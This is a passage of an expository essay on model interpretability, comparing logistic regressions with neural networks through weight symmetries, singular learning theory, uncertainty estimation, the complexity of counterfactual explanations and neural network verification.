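The underlying error doesn't depend on how readable a model is. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, points out that people blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that all such models share, and that linear models can't tell essential correlations from spurious ones either. The pneumonia project supports this, since the rules and the logistic regression both picked up the pattern. Because those models were readable, people had a chance to notice it.

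### Lipton's objection

In the earlier paper, Lipton disputes the common belief that linear models, such as logistic regression, are always easier to interpret than deep networks. He bases his argument on three properties that a transparent model might have.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from the inputs and coefficients in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, coefficient and step has its own intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its fitting procedure behaves, for example by proving that the procedure will reach a single best solution on data they haven't seen.

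A logistic regression can lose the first two. With 10,000 inputs, a person who needed ten seconds to multiply each input by its weight and add the result to the total would take almost 28 hours to work out one prediction. Lipton suggests that a very large linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A linear model loses decomposability when its inputs are hard to understand. To compete with a network on complicated data, it often needs inputs that specialists have engineered from the raw measurements. For example, a hospital model might use the steepest six-hour fall in blood pressure divided by its usual variation. The coefficient of such a variable is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to find. A network can often work directly from the blood pressure readings, which any nurse understands. Lipton cites his own work on hospital records, in which linear models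 came close to networks only when given inputs like these.

Lipton concedes that linear models have more algorithmic transparency than neural networks, but there are exceptions for logistic regression. When the inputs perfectly separate the classes, no finite best solution exists, and if one input is an exact copy of another, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. Statisticians know when these failures occur and software can check for them, but nothing comparable exists for the training of a large network.

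Many logistic regressions are small and have meaningful inputs, so Lipton's objection doesn't seem to apply to most of the models in this comparison. The illness model has two inputs, and a doctor can read a list of 46. But these models are readable because they are small and their inputs are familiar, and a weighted sum doesn't guarantee readability. The neural network in Lipton's comparison is compact, whereas people usually worry about large ones such as Kimi K3, which nobody will simulate by hand.

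Small models can also mislead people in the ways described above; the flu example had only two inputs. In his 2017 paper, Lipton calls a linear model interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining which things in the world its predictions depend on.

### Experiments on whether people can follow a model

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can simulate a small model. They recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education, and paid them $3.50 each. They analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition right and said they had really tried.

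Each participant worked with a logistic regression, a small neural network and a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The models had two, three or five inputs. Slack and colleagues labelled the inputs with letters so that participants could not use outside knowledge. For the logistic regression and the network, participants used a worksheet to do the multiplications and additions one line at a time, and had to say whether the final answer was "yes" or "no". Then one input changed slightly and they had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for working through the model again.

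| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| After a small change | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on the original input. This isn't surprising, because the worksheets were nearly the same, except that the network's was longer. Some people took more than half an hour over it. The difference appeared after the small change. A participant using logistic regression could multiply the change by one coefficient and adjust the total, but in the network the change passed through several neurons, some of which might switch on or off.

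Slack and colleagues conclude that people's answers about the changed input to the network were not distinguishable from guessing. This conclusion depends on a strict correction, in which they multiplied every p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered. The correction raised the p-value for this test from about 0.03 to 0.78, so a few participants may have been doing more than guessing.

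The networks were tiny. The paper's text describes a single hidden layer of three neurons, although its worksheet has two such layers. Even with two layers and five inputs, a network would have had only 34 adjustable numbers. If people struggle at that size, they shouldn't expect to follow larger networks this way, but the experiment is little evidence of anything else about larger networks.

The scores for logistic regression are also low. Half the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would score about 50%. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, a score of 62% to 64% would mean that only about a quarter of the participants worked it out, compared with more than half for decision trees. Slack and colleagues count logistic regression as interpretable because people did better than chance, but they describe their tasks as only a minimum requirement. A loan officer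 who uses the same model every day, with inputs called "income" and "debt", would probably do better than a newcomer who has to multiply −0.26 by an input called c.

### Experts and the S-shaped curve

Slack and colleagues summarise experiments by two other groups on which models people find easiest to follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran randomised experiments of a similar size and found that people predicted a model's output best when they could see its calculations. Lage and colleagues tested 900 people on sets of logical rules and found that more complicated rules slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy.

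Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used linear models, which predict a quantity directly, with two or eight inputs. Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* that this avoids the step from log-odds to probability, where they suspected people get lost. For example, if an input has a coefficient of 1.61, a one-unit increase raises one person's risk from 10% to 36% and another's from 25% to 62.5%. If the cutoff for high risk is 50%, only the second person crosses it.

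To test their suspicion, they surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan, their own employer. Of the 101 people they invited, 46 responded, and they analysed the answers of the 36 who completed the training questions and answered enough of the rest. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the coefficients of two models with two inputs each, along with an example input and both outputs. One input then changed, and participants had to say whether each output would go up or down and by roughly how much (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), or answer "don't know".

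One of the two models was always a logistic regression. The other was a straight-line approximation of it, which divides the coefficients by about 5.2, adds one half, and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. In one scenario the logistic regression was

log-odds = −0.113 + 0.301x₁ + 0.614x₂

and x₁ rose from −9.438 to −5.983 while x₂ stayed at 1. The log-odds go from −2.34 to −1.30, which takes the probability from 0.09 to 0.21, so the right answer is "around 0.1". For the straight-line model, it's enough to multiply its coefficient of 0.058 by the change of 3.455, which gives 0.2.

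People judged the direction of the change almost as well for logistic regression as for the straight line, with success rates differing by somewhere between 3 and 16 percentage points. For the size of the change, the difference was between 23 and 50 points. Most answers about size were right for the straight line. For logistic regression, the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and only a few were right.

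This is good evidence that people cannot judge the size of an effect on a probability by looking at coefficients. It's weaker evidence that skilled people can't use a logistic regression, because Dervovic and colleagues didn't tell participants that the model was one. Without the formula, participants had to guess the curve's shape from three training examples. The instructions allowed calculators but suggested trusting intuition over calculation. Anyone who knew the formula and had a calculator could have found the exact answer in under a minute.

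The straight-line version turns every risk below about 7% into zero and every risk above about 93% into certainty, which would be unacceptable for a rare disease. A clinic could instead keep the logistic regression and print the change in probability for a few typical patients, as in the table for smokers aged 30, 50 and 70.

People may still not trust their own reading of a model, even when it is correct. Only one participant in the survey found the logistic regression easier to use, and 13 preferred the straight line. Most chose neither, even though they had mostly answered correctly with the straight line. Dervovic and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone who explains a model to people should also give them a way to check their understanding.

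## Why can a network's weights not be read like coefficients?

In the illness model, the effect of smoking is a single coefficient, 0.7. None of the XOR network's nine weights is the effect of x₁, partly because x₁ has no single effect. The weights also belong to neurons that nobody gave a meaning, and they could take many other values without changing any output.

### An input with several effects

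Switching x₁ on raises the XOR network's log-odds by 2 when x₂ is off, from −1 to 1, and lowers them by 2 when x₂ is on, from 1 to −1. Statisticians call this an interaction. The average effect of x₁ depends on how often x₂ is on. It is zero if x₂ is on for half the population and +1 if x₂ is on for a quarter of it, but neither average matches the effect for any individual, which is always +2 or −2.

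Logistic regression can include interactions too, but an analyst has to add them. With a product term, as in log-odds = −1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₁x₂, the effect of x₁ is 2 − 4x₂, which can be read from the formula. Even here, the coefficient 2 is the effect of x₁ only when x₂ is zero. If the analyst instead codes x₂ as −½ for off and ½ for on, the same model has a coefficient of zero for x₁.

The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data allow 1,035 products of two inputs and 15,180 products of three. An analyst who adds a few of these products to a logistic regression chooses which ones to include, and each gets its own coefficient. A network can learn any of these interactions during training, but its weights are not labeled to show which ones it learned.

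### Neurons without names

The weight −4 in the XOR network affects the answer only when both inputs are on, because h₂ is inactive otherwise. If the constant in h₂ were 0 instead of −1, h₂ would be identical to h₁, and the same −4 would push the answer towards "no" whenever either input was on.

A person can work out what the weights mean for two neurons whose inputs have names. But in a deep network, most neurons receive the activations of other neurons, which have no names, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

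The data may not even determine what the neurons stand for. Here is another network for the XOR rule:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

log-odds = −1 + 2h₁ + 2h₂

This network gives the same log-odds as the original on all four inputs, but its neurons stand for "x₁ without x₂" and "x₂ without x₁". Both networks therefore fit any data made of zeros and ones equally well. Their outputs differ on other inputs. For example, when both inputs are one half, the original gives log-odds of 1 and this one gives −1.

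### Different weights for the same function

Other changes to the weights don't affect the output for any input. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the XOR network, along with their weights, leaves the sum the same. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! equivalent orderings, a number with 158 digits.

With ReLU, a neuron's incoming weights and constant can also be multiplied by any positive number without changing the network's output, as long as its outgoing weight is divided by the same number. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula. With a factor of 10, the second neuron becomes ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10) and its outgoing weight becomes −0.4. The activation is ten times larger, but the outgoing weight is a tenth of its previous size, so the neuron contributes the same amount to the output. *Sharp Covering-Number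 Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one such free factor for every hidden neuron. It also notes that this rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh, whose outputs don't scale in proportion to their inputs.

This resembles a change of units. If the illness model measured age in months rather than years, the coefficient for age would be about 0.004 instead of 0.05. Unlike age, though, a hidden neuron's activation has no stated unit.

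Language models have even more freedom in their weights. An attention head, a unit within the model, compares word pieces by multiplying two vectors. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that any invertible matrix can transform the weights that produce one vector, as long as a matching change to the weights that produce the other cancels it. If the vectors have 128 entries, the matrix has 16,384 numbers that can be varied for each head without affecting the output.

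These symmetries undermine the idea of a standard error. Suppose researchers retrain the XOR network many times on fresh samples and always get the same function, with the neurons in one order half the time and in the other order the rest. The outgoing weight of the second neuron is then sometimes −4 and sometimes 2. Its standard deviation is 3, although nothing about the model's behaviour has varied. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives

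log-odds = −1 − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − ½)

which never answers "yes". Averaging the coefficients of two similar logistic regressions would give another similar logistic regression.

A test of whether one particular weight is zero has the same defect, because the answer depends partly on how the neurons are numbered. An analyst could try to remove the ambiguity by convention, such as sorting the neurons and fixing the scale of each, and for some networks this is enough. Zhao and colleagues report that for tanh networks, under known conditions, two networks that compute the same function can differ only in the order of their neurons and in pairs of reversed signs. ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron that never becomes active can have any outgoing weight without changing the function.

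### Chatterjee and Sudijono's comparison

Conventions also fail when a neuron contributes nothing, and this can happen in very small networks. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, compare a logistic regression on one input with a network that has one hidden neuron:

logistic regression: f(x) = σ(α + βx)

network: f(x) = γ + δσ(α + βx)

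Here σ is the sigmoid, and the two extra parameters let the network shift and stretch the S-shaped curve. Consider these two settings of the network:

| α | β | γ | δ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ for every x |
| 3 | −7 | ½ | 0 | ½ for every x |

In the second row, δ = 0 disconnects the neuron, so α and β could be any numbers. The network's parameters are not identifiable, so even unlimited data could not determine them uniquely. In the logistic regression, only α = β = 0 gives ½ for every x.

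The Fisher information matrix fails as well. When β = 0, the term σ(α + βx) is the same number for every x. With α = 0 it is ½, so raising δ by 0.02 raises every output by 0.01, and lowering γ by 0.01 cancels the change exactly. If the outcomes have random noise with a variance of 1, each record adds the following to the part of the matrix for γ and δ:

| | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 1 | ½ |
| δ | ½ | ¼ |

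As with the smoking coefficient, inverting the matrix requires a division, but here the divisor is 1 × ¼ − ½ × ½, which is zero. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and statisticians call it singular. In *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models*, Labouriau (2026) describes such a model as locally flat in some direction, along which consistent estimation is impossible.

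The failure at β = 0 is a problem because analysts often want to test the hypothesis that x makes no difference. In logistic regression, the matrix has an inverse at β = 0 as long as x varies.

Chatterjee and Sudijono prove two theorems about what such models can learn when they predict a quantity and are judged by average squared error. Both theorems concern the best possible fit with unlimited data.

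The first result is that whenever the average outcome depends on the inputs, the best network of a given shape predicts better than a constant. One hidden layer is enough, but with ReLU the last hidden layer needs at least two neurons, and with sigmoid or tanh the inputs must vary continuously. The proof first shows that some straight cut through the input space separates the records into two groups with different average outcomes. With large enough weights, a network can approximate a step along that cut. Its final layer then sets the height of the step, which a plain logistic regression can't do because its curve always runs from 0 to 1.

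The second theorem covers smooth models that can predict a constant. If the parameters are identifiable at that constant prediction and the Fisher information matrix is invertible, then under some technical conditions there is a pattern that the model misses completely, meaning that the outcome depends on the inputs but the model's best fit is the constant. Small parameter changes can move a model with few parameters away from a constant prediction in only a few directions, so the proof constructs a small pattern at right angles to all of them. For example, a logistic regression on inputs with a bell-shaped distribution misses any sufficiently weak symmetric pattern, such as a slightly higher probability of illness at both unusually low and unusually high values.

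The XOR rule is an even simpler case. A dataset might have 100 records of each of the four combinations of two on/off inputs, x₁ and x₂, with the outcome "yes" whenever exactly one input is on. If the intercept and both coefficients are zero, every predicted probability is ½. The residuals are ½ when exactly one input is on and −½ otherwise. They sum to zero across all records, among those with x₁ on, and among those with x₂ on. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore zero in every direction. Because a logistic regression's log-likelihood is concave, this is the best fit.

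Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.2, so the software would report two coefficients of zero, each with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.39. These intervals rule out an odds ratio above 1.5 for either input, even though the two inputs together determine the outcome. The second theorem doesn't apply to this model because there are only four distinct combinations of input values, but the error is of the same kind. The network's two hidden neurons reproduce the pattern exactly, as h₁ − 2h₂.

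Chatterjee and Sudijono take the two theorems to suggest that a lack of identifiability distinguishes networks from other smooth parametric models. That is fair if it means that a model which never misses a relationship can't satisfy the identifiability conditions. But non-identifiability doesn't in itself make a model powerful. For example, no data could separate b from c in the formula log-odds = a + (b + c)x, and this model can learn only what an ordinary logistic regression can.

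The first theorem also guarantees very little in practice, because the best network might beat a constant by only a tiny margin, and training might not find that network. A logistic regression that includes the product x₁x₂ does capture the XOR pattern, but it would normally still be identifiable, so it would fail to capture some other pattern.

### Standard errors and likelihood-ratio tests

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is singular for all nontrivial weights, not only at special points such as β = 0. The free scaling factors alone are enough to cause this. The matrix is also singular in any yes-or-no network with more weights than records, because each record can determine at most one combination of weights.

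Software that doesn't check for a singular matrix may still report standard errors. Rounding errors can make the matrix look barely invertible, which gives enormous standard errors. A penalty on large weights makes the matrix properly invertible, but in directions that the data don't constrain, the standard errors then reflect the penalty.

Likelihood-ratio tests are unreliable for a different reason. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the XOR network needs a third hidden neuron. If it doesn't, the neuron's outgoing weight is zero and its incoming weights could be anything. When the analyst fits the larger network, the fitting procedure searches over those incoming weights and keeps the ones that best fit the random noise in the data, so the resulting statistic is the largest of many. If the search amounted to 20 independent tries, the usual cut-off of 3.84 would produce a false positive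 64% of the time instead of 5%.

Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, worked out how the likelihood ratio statistic behaves for networks with one hidden layer. If the analyst knows the right number of neurons, the statistic follows the ordinary chi-squared distribution. If there are surplus neurons and the weights are bounded, it follows the distribution of the largest value of a random process. Rynkiewicz also cites an earlier result by Fukumizu showing that, without bounds on the weights, the statistic can keep growing with the logarithm of the number of records, so no fixed cut-off is safe.

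Geneticists have the same difficulty when they search a chromosome for a disease gene, because they can't estimate the gene's location if there is no gene. Ekvall, Hössjer and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information*, derive the correct distribution for a broad class of such problems, and it is again that of a maximum over all possible locations. A geneticist searches one chromosome, whereas a surplus neuron in a large network may have thousands of incoming weights. Developers also give modern networks far more neurons than they could justify one by one, so "the right number" of neurons may not mean much.

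### Singular learning theory

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models like these. Rather than locating the best weights, it measures the volume of weight settings around them that perform almost as well.

In a model with two parameters, u and v, some settings bring the loss (the error that training reduces) within a small tolerance of its minimum. If the loss is u² + v², these settings form a disc, and making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the disc's area 100 times smaller. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use the example (u + v)², where the loss depends only on the sum of the parameters. The settings within the tolerance then form a strip. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter makes the strip ten times narrower but no shorter,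 so its area is only ten times smaller.

The area is proportional to the tolerance ε in the first case and to ε^½ in the second. The exponent is the local learning coefficient, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced for trained networks. In an ordinary model it is half the number of parameters, which gives 1.5 for the illness model. Every direction in which the weights can change without changing the network's output lowers it. The XOR network has nine weights but two free scaling factors, so its coefficient is at most 3.5 instead of 4.5. Doubling the coefficient gives an effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number.

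The learning coefficient can be used to compare models. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing them, adds a penalty for each parameter, so using it would almost never lead to choosing a large network. Murfet and colleagues call applying it to neural networks a mathematical error, because its derivation assumes an invertible Fisher information matrix. The corrected penalty is the learning coefficient times the logarithm of the number of records, and it may be far smaller.

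The local learning coefficient is hard to calculate. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), mathematicians have exact values for certain families of networks and only upper bounds for others. Lau and colleagues estimate it by randomly sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

Ji and colleagues examined this approach in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, on the task of closing nested brackets. The usual method of sampling weight settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it wasn't measuring the immediate surroundings of the trained weights. When they sampled only settings that preserved the predictions, the Fisher information matrix accounted for almost all of the estimate.

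The estimates carried some information about the model's parts. Ji and colleagues ranked 144 components by their estimated local learning coefficients and by how much the predictions changed when each was removed. The rankings' correlation was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. At best, the local learning coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain a network or one of its parts. It can't show what any weight means or provide a margin of error for one.

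### Uncertainty that does not depend on the labelling

Swapping or rescaling neurons does not change any prediction, so it still makes sense to measure how certain a prediction is. One common method, an ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting weights and measures how much their predictions vary. Another switches off random neurons and records how the output varies. Bayesian neural networks replace each weight with a range of plausible values. *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares* (2025) proves a bound on the error of individual predictions that holds for finite datasets and for networks with more weights than records.

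The practical methods are less dependable than the intervals for a well-behaved logistic regression. *Supervised Learning of Random Neural Architectures Structured by Latent Random Fields* (2025) reports that their coverage error is typically 5% to 15% when outcomes are far from bell-shaped, so an interval that should contain the outcome 95% of the time might contain it only 80% to 90%.

An analyst who wants margins of error for the effects of particular inputs can keep those inputs out of the network and give them ordinary coefficients. *Neural Network-based Partial-Linear Single-Index Models for Environmental Mixtures Analysis* (2025) combines a network with such coefficients and notes that methods for estimating the uncertainty of predictions don't supply the coefficients' standard errors. It obtains them with the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data.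 The refits can be compared because each coefficient belongs to the same input every time.

Classical inference also works on the last layer of a network. In *Generalized Neural Distributional Regression*, da Silva, Cancho and Suzuki (2026) train the whole network, then freeze every layer except the last and refit that layer until the log-likelihood stops rising. For a yes-or-no outcome, this refit is a logistic regression whose inputs are the activations of the last hidden layer. They recommend four or fewer neurons in that hidden layer, so that the refit has few parameters to estimate.

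In the XOR network, this means treating h₁ and h₂ as given. Suppose there are 100 records for each combination of inputs, and the outcomes match the network's probabilities of 27% and 73%. The outgoing weight of h₂ then has a standard error of about 0.45 and a confidence interval from −4.9 to −3.1. When only x₁ is on, the confidence interval for the probability of "yes" is 67% to 79%. Rescaling h₂ would change its weight and standard error by the same factor but would not change the probability.

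These intervals treat the frozen layers as if they were known in advance. A new sample would have produced different hidden neurons, and the method ignores that uncertainty, so the intervals are probably too narrow. We also can't learn what h₂ stands for from a standard error.

Another option is to estimate a summary of the fitted function, such as the earlier sum of the smoking and nicotine coefficients. Ballarin, Gonon and Grigoryeva (2026), in *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves*, apply this idea to networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so that only the output layer is fitted. As such a network grows, its neurons inevitably come to overlap, and the matrix needed for standard errors approaches a singular one. Ballarin and colleagues show that an analyst can still get valid confidence intervals for suitable summaries, such as the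 function's value at a chosen point, provided the data contain enough information about that summary. In one of their examples the matrix is exactly singular. Their theory of intervals doesn't extend to networks with trained hidden layers.

The analyst still has to choose a summary that answers the question. For the XOR network, a large sample could show that the average effect of x₁ on the log-odds is very close to zero, but the effect with x₂ on minus the effect with x₂ off is −4. Neither summary depends on the neurons' labels or scaling.

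## What would have to change for the model to decide otherwise?

When a bank's model rejects a borrower, the borrower may ask what would have to be different for the model to approve the loan. This question concerns only inputs and outputs, so it has the same precise meaning for a neural network as for a logistic regression, however one numbers or scales the network's neurons. Researchers call an answer such as "with a guarantor, you would have got the loan" a counterfactual explanation, and they usually look for the smallest change that works. A short calculation finds that change for a logistic regression, but the search can take too long to complete for a large network.

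### Flipping inputs in order

An invented credit model has five yes/no inputs and approves a loan when the log-odds are above zero:

log-odds of approval = −1 + 1.5 × steady job + 1.1 × guarantor + 0.8 × savings − 2.0 × missed payment − 0.6 × other loan

One borrower has a steady job, a missed payment and another loan, but no guarantor or savings. The log-odds are −1 + 1.5 − 2.0 − 0.6 = −2.1, so the model rejects the application. To find the smallest change, an analyst ranks the inputs by how far flipping each one would move the log-odds towards "yes":

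| Change | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|
| Remove the missed payment | +2.0 |
| Add a guarantor | +1.1 |
| Add savings | +0.8 |
| Pay off the other loan | +0.6 |
| Lose the steady job | −1.5 |

The analyst then makes the changes from the top down until the decision flips. Removing the missed payment brings the log-odds to −0.1, and then adding a guarantor brings them to 1.0, so flipping the decision takes at least two changes. The method is exact because the effects add up. No other pair of changes can move the log-odds further than the top two rows, so if those two had failed, every pair would have.

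The borrower can't erase a missed payment, so the analyst can delete that row and start again. The answer then becomes a guarantor, savings and repayment of the other loan, which together give 0.4. If an input is a quantity, such as income, the analyst divides the shortfall in log-odds by the input's coefficient to find how much it must change.

The same method can fail for a network. Here is one with five yes/no inputs, all of them off at the start:

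h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(0.9x₃ + 0.7x₄ + 0.6x₅)

log-odds = −2 + 3h₁ + h₂

Flipping x₁ or x₂ alone does nothing, so the ranking starts with x₃, x₄ and x₅. It takes all three to get a "yes", with log-odds of 0.2. But flipping x₁ and x₂ together gives log-odds of 1, so two changes would have been enough. Ranking the inputs again after each flip doesn't help, because x₁ has no effect until x₂ is on, and vice versa.

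With five inputs, the analyst can try all 31 possible sets of changes, but with 46 yes/no inputs, there are more than 4 billion ways to choose ten to change.

### How the cost grows

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied whether a cleverer method could avoid such a search. They compared how fast the work grows with model size for different kinds of model with yes/no inputs. Their linear models make the same decisions as a logistic regression with a cut-off of 50%.

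| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many combinations of the other inputs give "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

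"Polynomial" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in this case by running the network on the changed inputs. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP. A polynomial method for one would give a polynomial method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

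The proof that the smallest change is hard to find starts from vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. Suppose a town wants to film every road with as few cameras as possible, and a camera at a junction covers all the roads that meet there. A network can represent this with one input per junction (1 for a camera, 0 for none) and one hidden neuron per road, ReLU(1 − xᵢ − xⱼ), where i and j are the junctions at its ends. The neuron's activation is 1 if neither junction has a camera and 0 otherwise. If the log-odds are ½ minus the sum of these activations, the network outputs "yes" only when every road is covered. Starting from no cameras, the smallest change that produces a "yes" is to add the fewest cameras that cover every road, so a fast method for finding the smallest change in any ReLU network would also solve vertex cover quickly.

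The middle rows of the table cover a different kind of explanation, the sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. In the credit model, the missed payment and the lack of a guarantor are together a sufficient reason for the rejection, because the log-odds would be −0.7 even if everything else were in the borrower's favour. The missed payment alone is not sufficient, because the log-odds could then reach 0.4. For a linear model, the ranking used to find the smallest change also finds the smallest sufficient reason.

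For a network, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute it, but confirming it may require ruling out every combination of values for the other inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete because it also requires searching over all possible sets of inputs. It would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

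Linear models lose their advantage over neural networks when the question is how many input combinations give "yes". For borrowers with a missed payment, the credit model's other four inputs have 16 combinations, and only one leads to approval. Counting the combinations that give "yes" is #P-complete for both kinds of model, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

Even so, Barceló and colleagues show that linear models allow shortcuts for counting. The credit model's coefficients are all multiples of 0.1, so its log-odds can take at most 61 values. Software can add the inputs one at a time and record how many combinations reach each total. With fifty such inputs and no coefficient larger than 2, there would be more than a quadrillion combinations but only about a thousand totals. If the coefficients aren't rounded, a fast method can still approximate the count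 as closely as the analyst likes. Under standard assumptions, neither shortcut works for networks in general.

### Harder questions about linear models

Suppose the bank claims that other loans never affect its decisions. The coefficient of −0.6 doesn't disprove this, because it might never be large enough to change a decision. Disproving it requires a borrower whose decision would change, such as one with a job, savings, a guarantor and a missed payment, whose log-odds are 0.4 without another loan and −0.2 with one.

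*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies sufficient reasons that hold for every borrower, meaning sets of inputs that always settle the decision. Checking whether a set qualifies is coNP-complete for both linear models and networks, and so is finding the smallest one. For networks, finding the smallest such set is easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason for one borrower, because only one set that works for every borrower has no superfluous members, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many sets without superfluous members. The result for linear models matters less in practice, because keeping track of totals works here too if the coefficients are rounded.

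The smallest change may also produce an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) uses a second model as a filter that accepts only realistic inputs. Finding the smallest change then becomes NP-complete for a linear model, even if the filter is also linear. The decision may require one weighted sum to be high enough while the filter requires another to be low enough, and a single ranking of the features can't account for both. If the filter is a neural network, finding the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, just as it is for a neural network.

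### Limits of the theorems

These theorems are about the worst case. A bank's network might not resemble a camera puzzle, and a solver may explain most of its decisions quickly.

The theorems also concern exact answers, but approximate ones can be hard to find too in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) scores each answer by the size of its changes plus how far the output misses the requested value. It proves that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best, unless P = NP. Sufficient reasons that only have to hold with high probability are also hard to find for networks, according to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026). Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for reasonably good counterfactuals instead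 of the best ones, and studying average cases.

Most of the proofs assume yes/no inputs, but finding the closest counterfactual for a ReLU network is known to be NP-hard with continuous inputs too. Artelt and colleagues consider it largely an open question how close the popular gradient-based methods come to the best answer.

People may not understand a model even when a computer can quickly answer questions about it. Barceló and colleagues say their notion of interpretability is not the definitive one. A computer can rank the inputs of Lipton's 10,000-input linear model almost instantly, but no one could follow the model's calculation. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the world. In the pneumonia project's logistic regression, asthma had a negative coefficient, so the smallest change that made a patient "low risk" could have been to give that patient asthma.

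### What exact solvers can do

For a given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to one weighted sum. An exact solver searches through these patterns, discarding large groups whenever it can prove that they contain no closer counterfactual. *CONFEX* (2025) notes that this approach is guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual if one exists.

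*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applies such a solver to 3,755 decisions by small networks with 7 to 60 inputs, 24 hidden neurons and at most 1,121 weights. The solver took a median of 0.08 seconds and at most 28 seconds, and the typical answer changed one input.

They made the problem easier by looking for a set of changes that are all needed, which isn't always the smallest set. In the five-input network above, changing x₃, x₄ and x₅ is such a set because leaving out any of the three would lose the "yes", even though changing x₁ and x₂ would have been enough. Their answers also list which inputs must keep their current values for the new decision to hold whatever happens to the rest. The median number of these inputs was 17, so a typical guarantee is "change this one thing and keep 17 others as they are".

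Finding the closest counterfactual takes longer. In *DASH*, Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran two exact methods on networks with two, four or eight layers of 64 neurons, using data on subjects such as credit and income. With a limit of 60 seconds per case, at least one method found an answer and proved it optimal in 3,448 of 5,400 cases. They report that earlier scaling experiments with exact methods stopped at about 18,000 weights.

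Network verifiers can handle larger models because they usually check only whether any input within a small distance of a given one gets a different decision. They try to find such an input or prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems for an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some let a single pixel vary, while others let all 150,528 input values vary slightly. The competition also included vision transformers, which use attention as language models do, but their designers had cut them down to two or three layers.

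Verifiers can still fail to reach an answer on much smaller networks. One team ran the winning program on 60,000 checks across six image classifiers whose training was meant to make such proofs possible. After 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 checks (5%) remained unresolved. For one of the networks, the share was 14%.

Eight of the 13 competing programs, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a required counterexample. To catch such errors, the competition includes 100 logic puzzles with known answers, which one researcher rewrote as ReLU networks.

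Language models are much further out of reach. Kimi K3 has about 20,000 times as many weights as the largest of these image classifiers. The competition's text problems use networks with only 128 hidden neurons, which classify sentences that another model has already converted into 30 numbers each.

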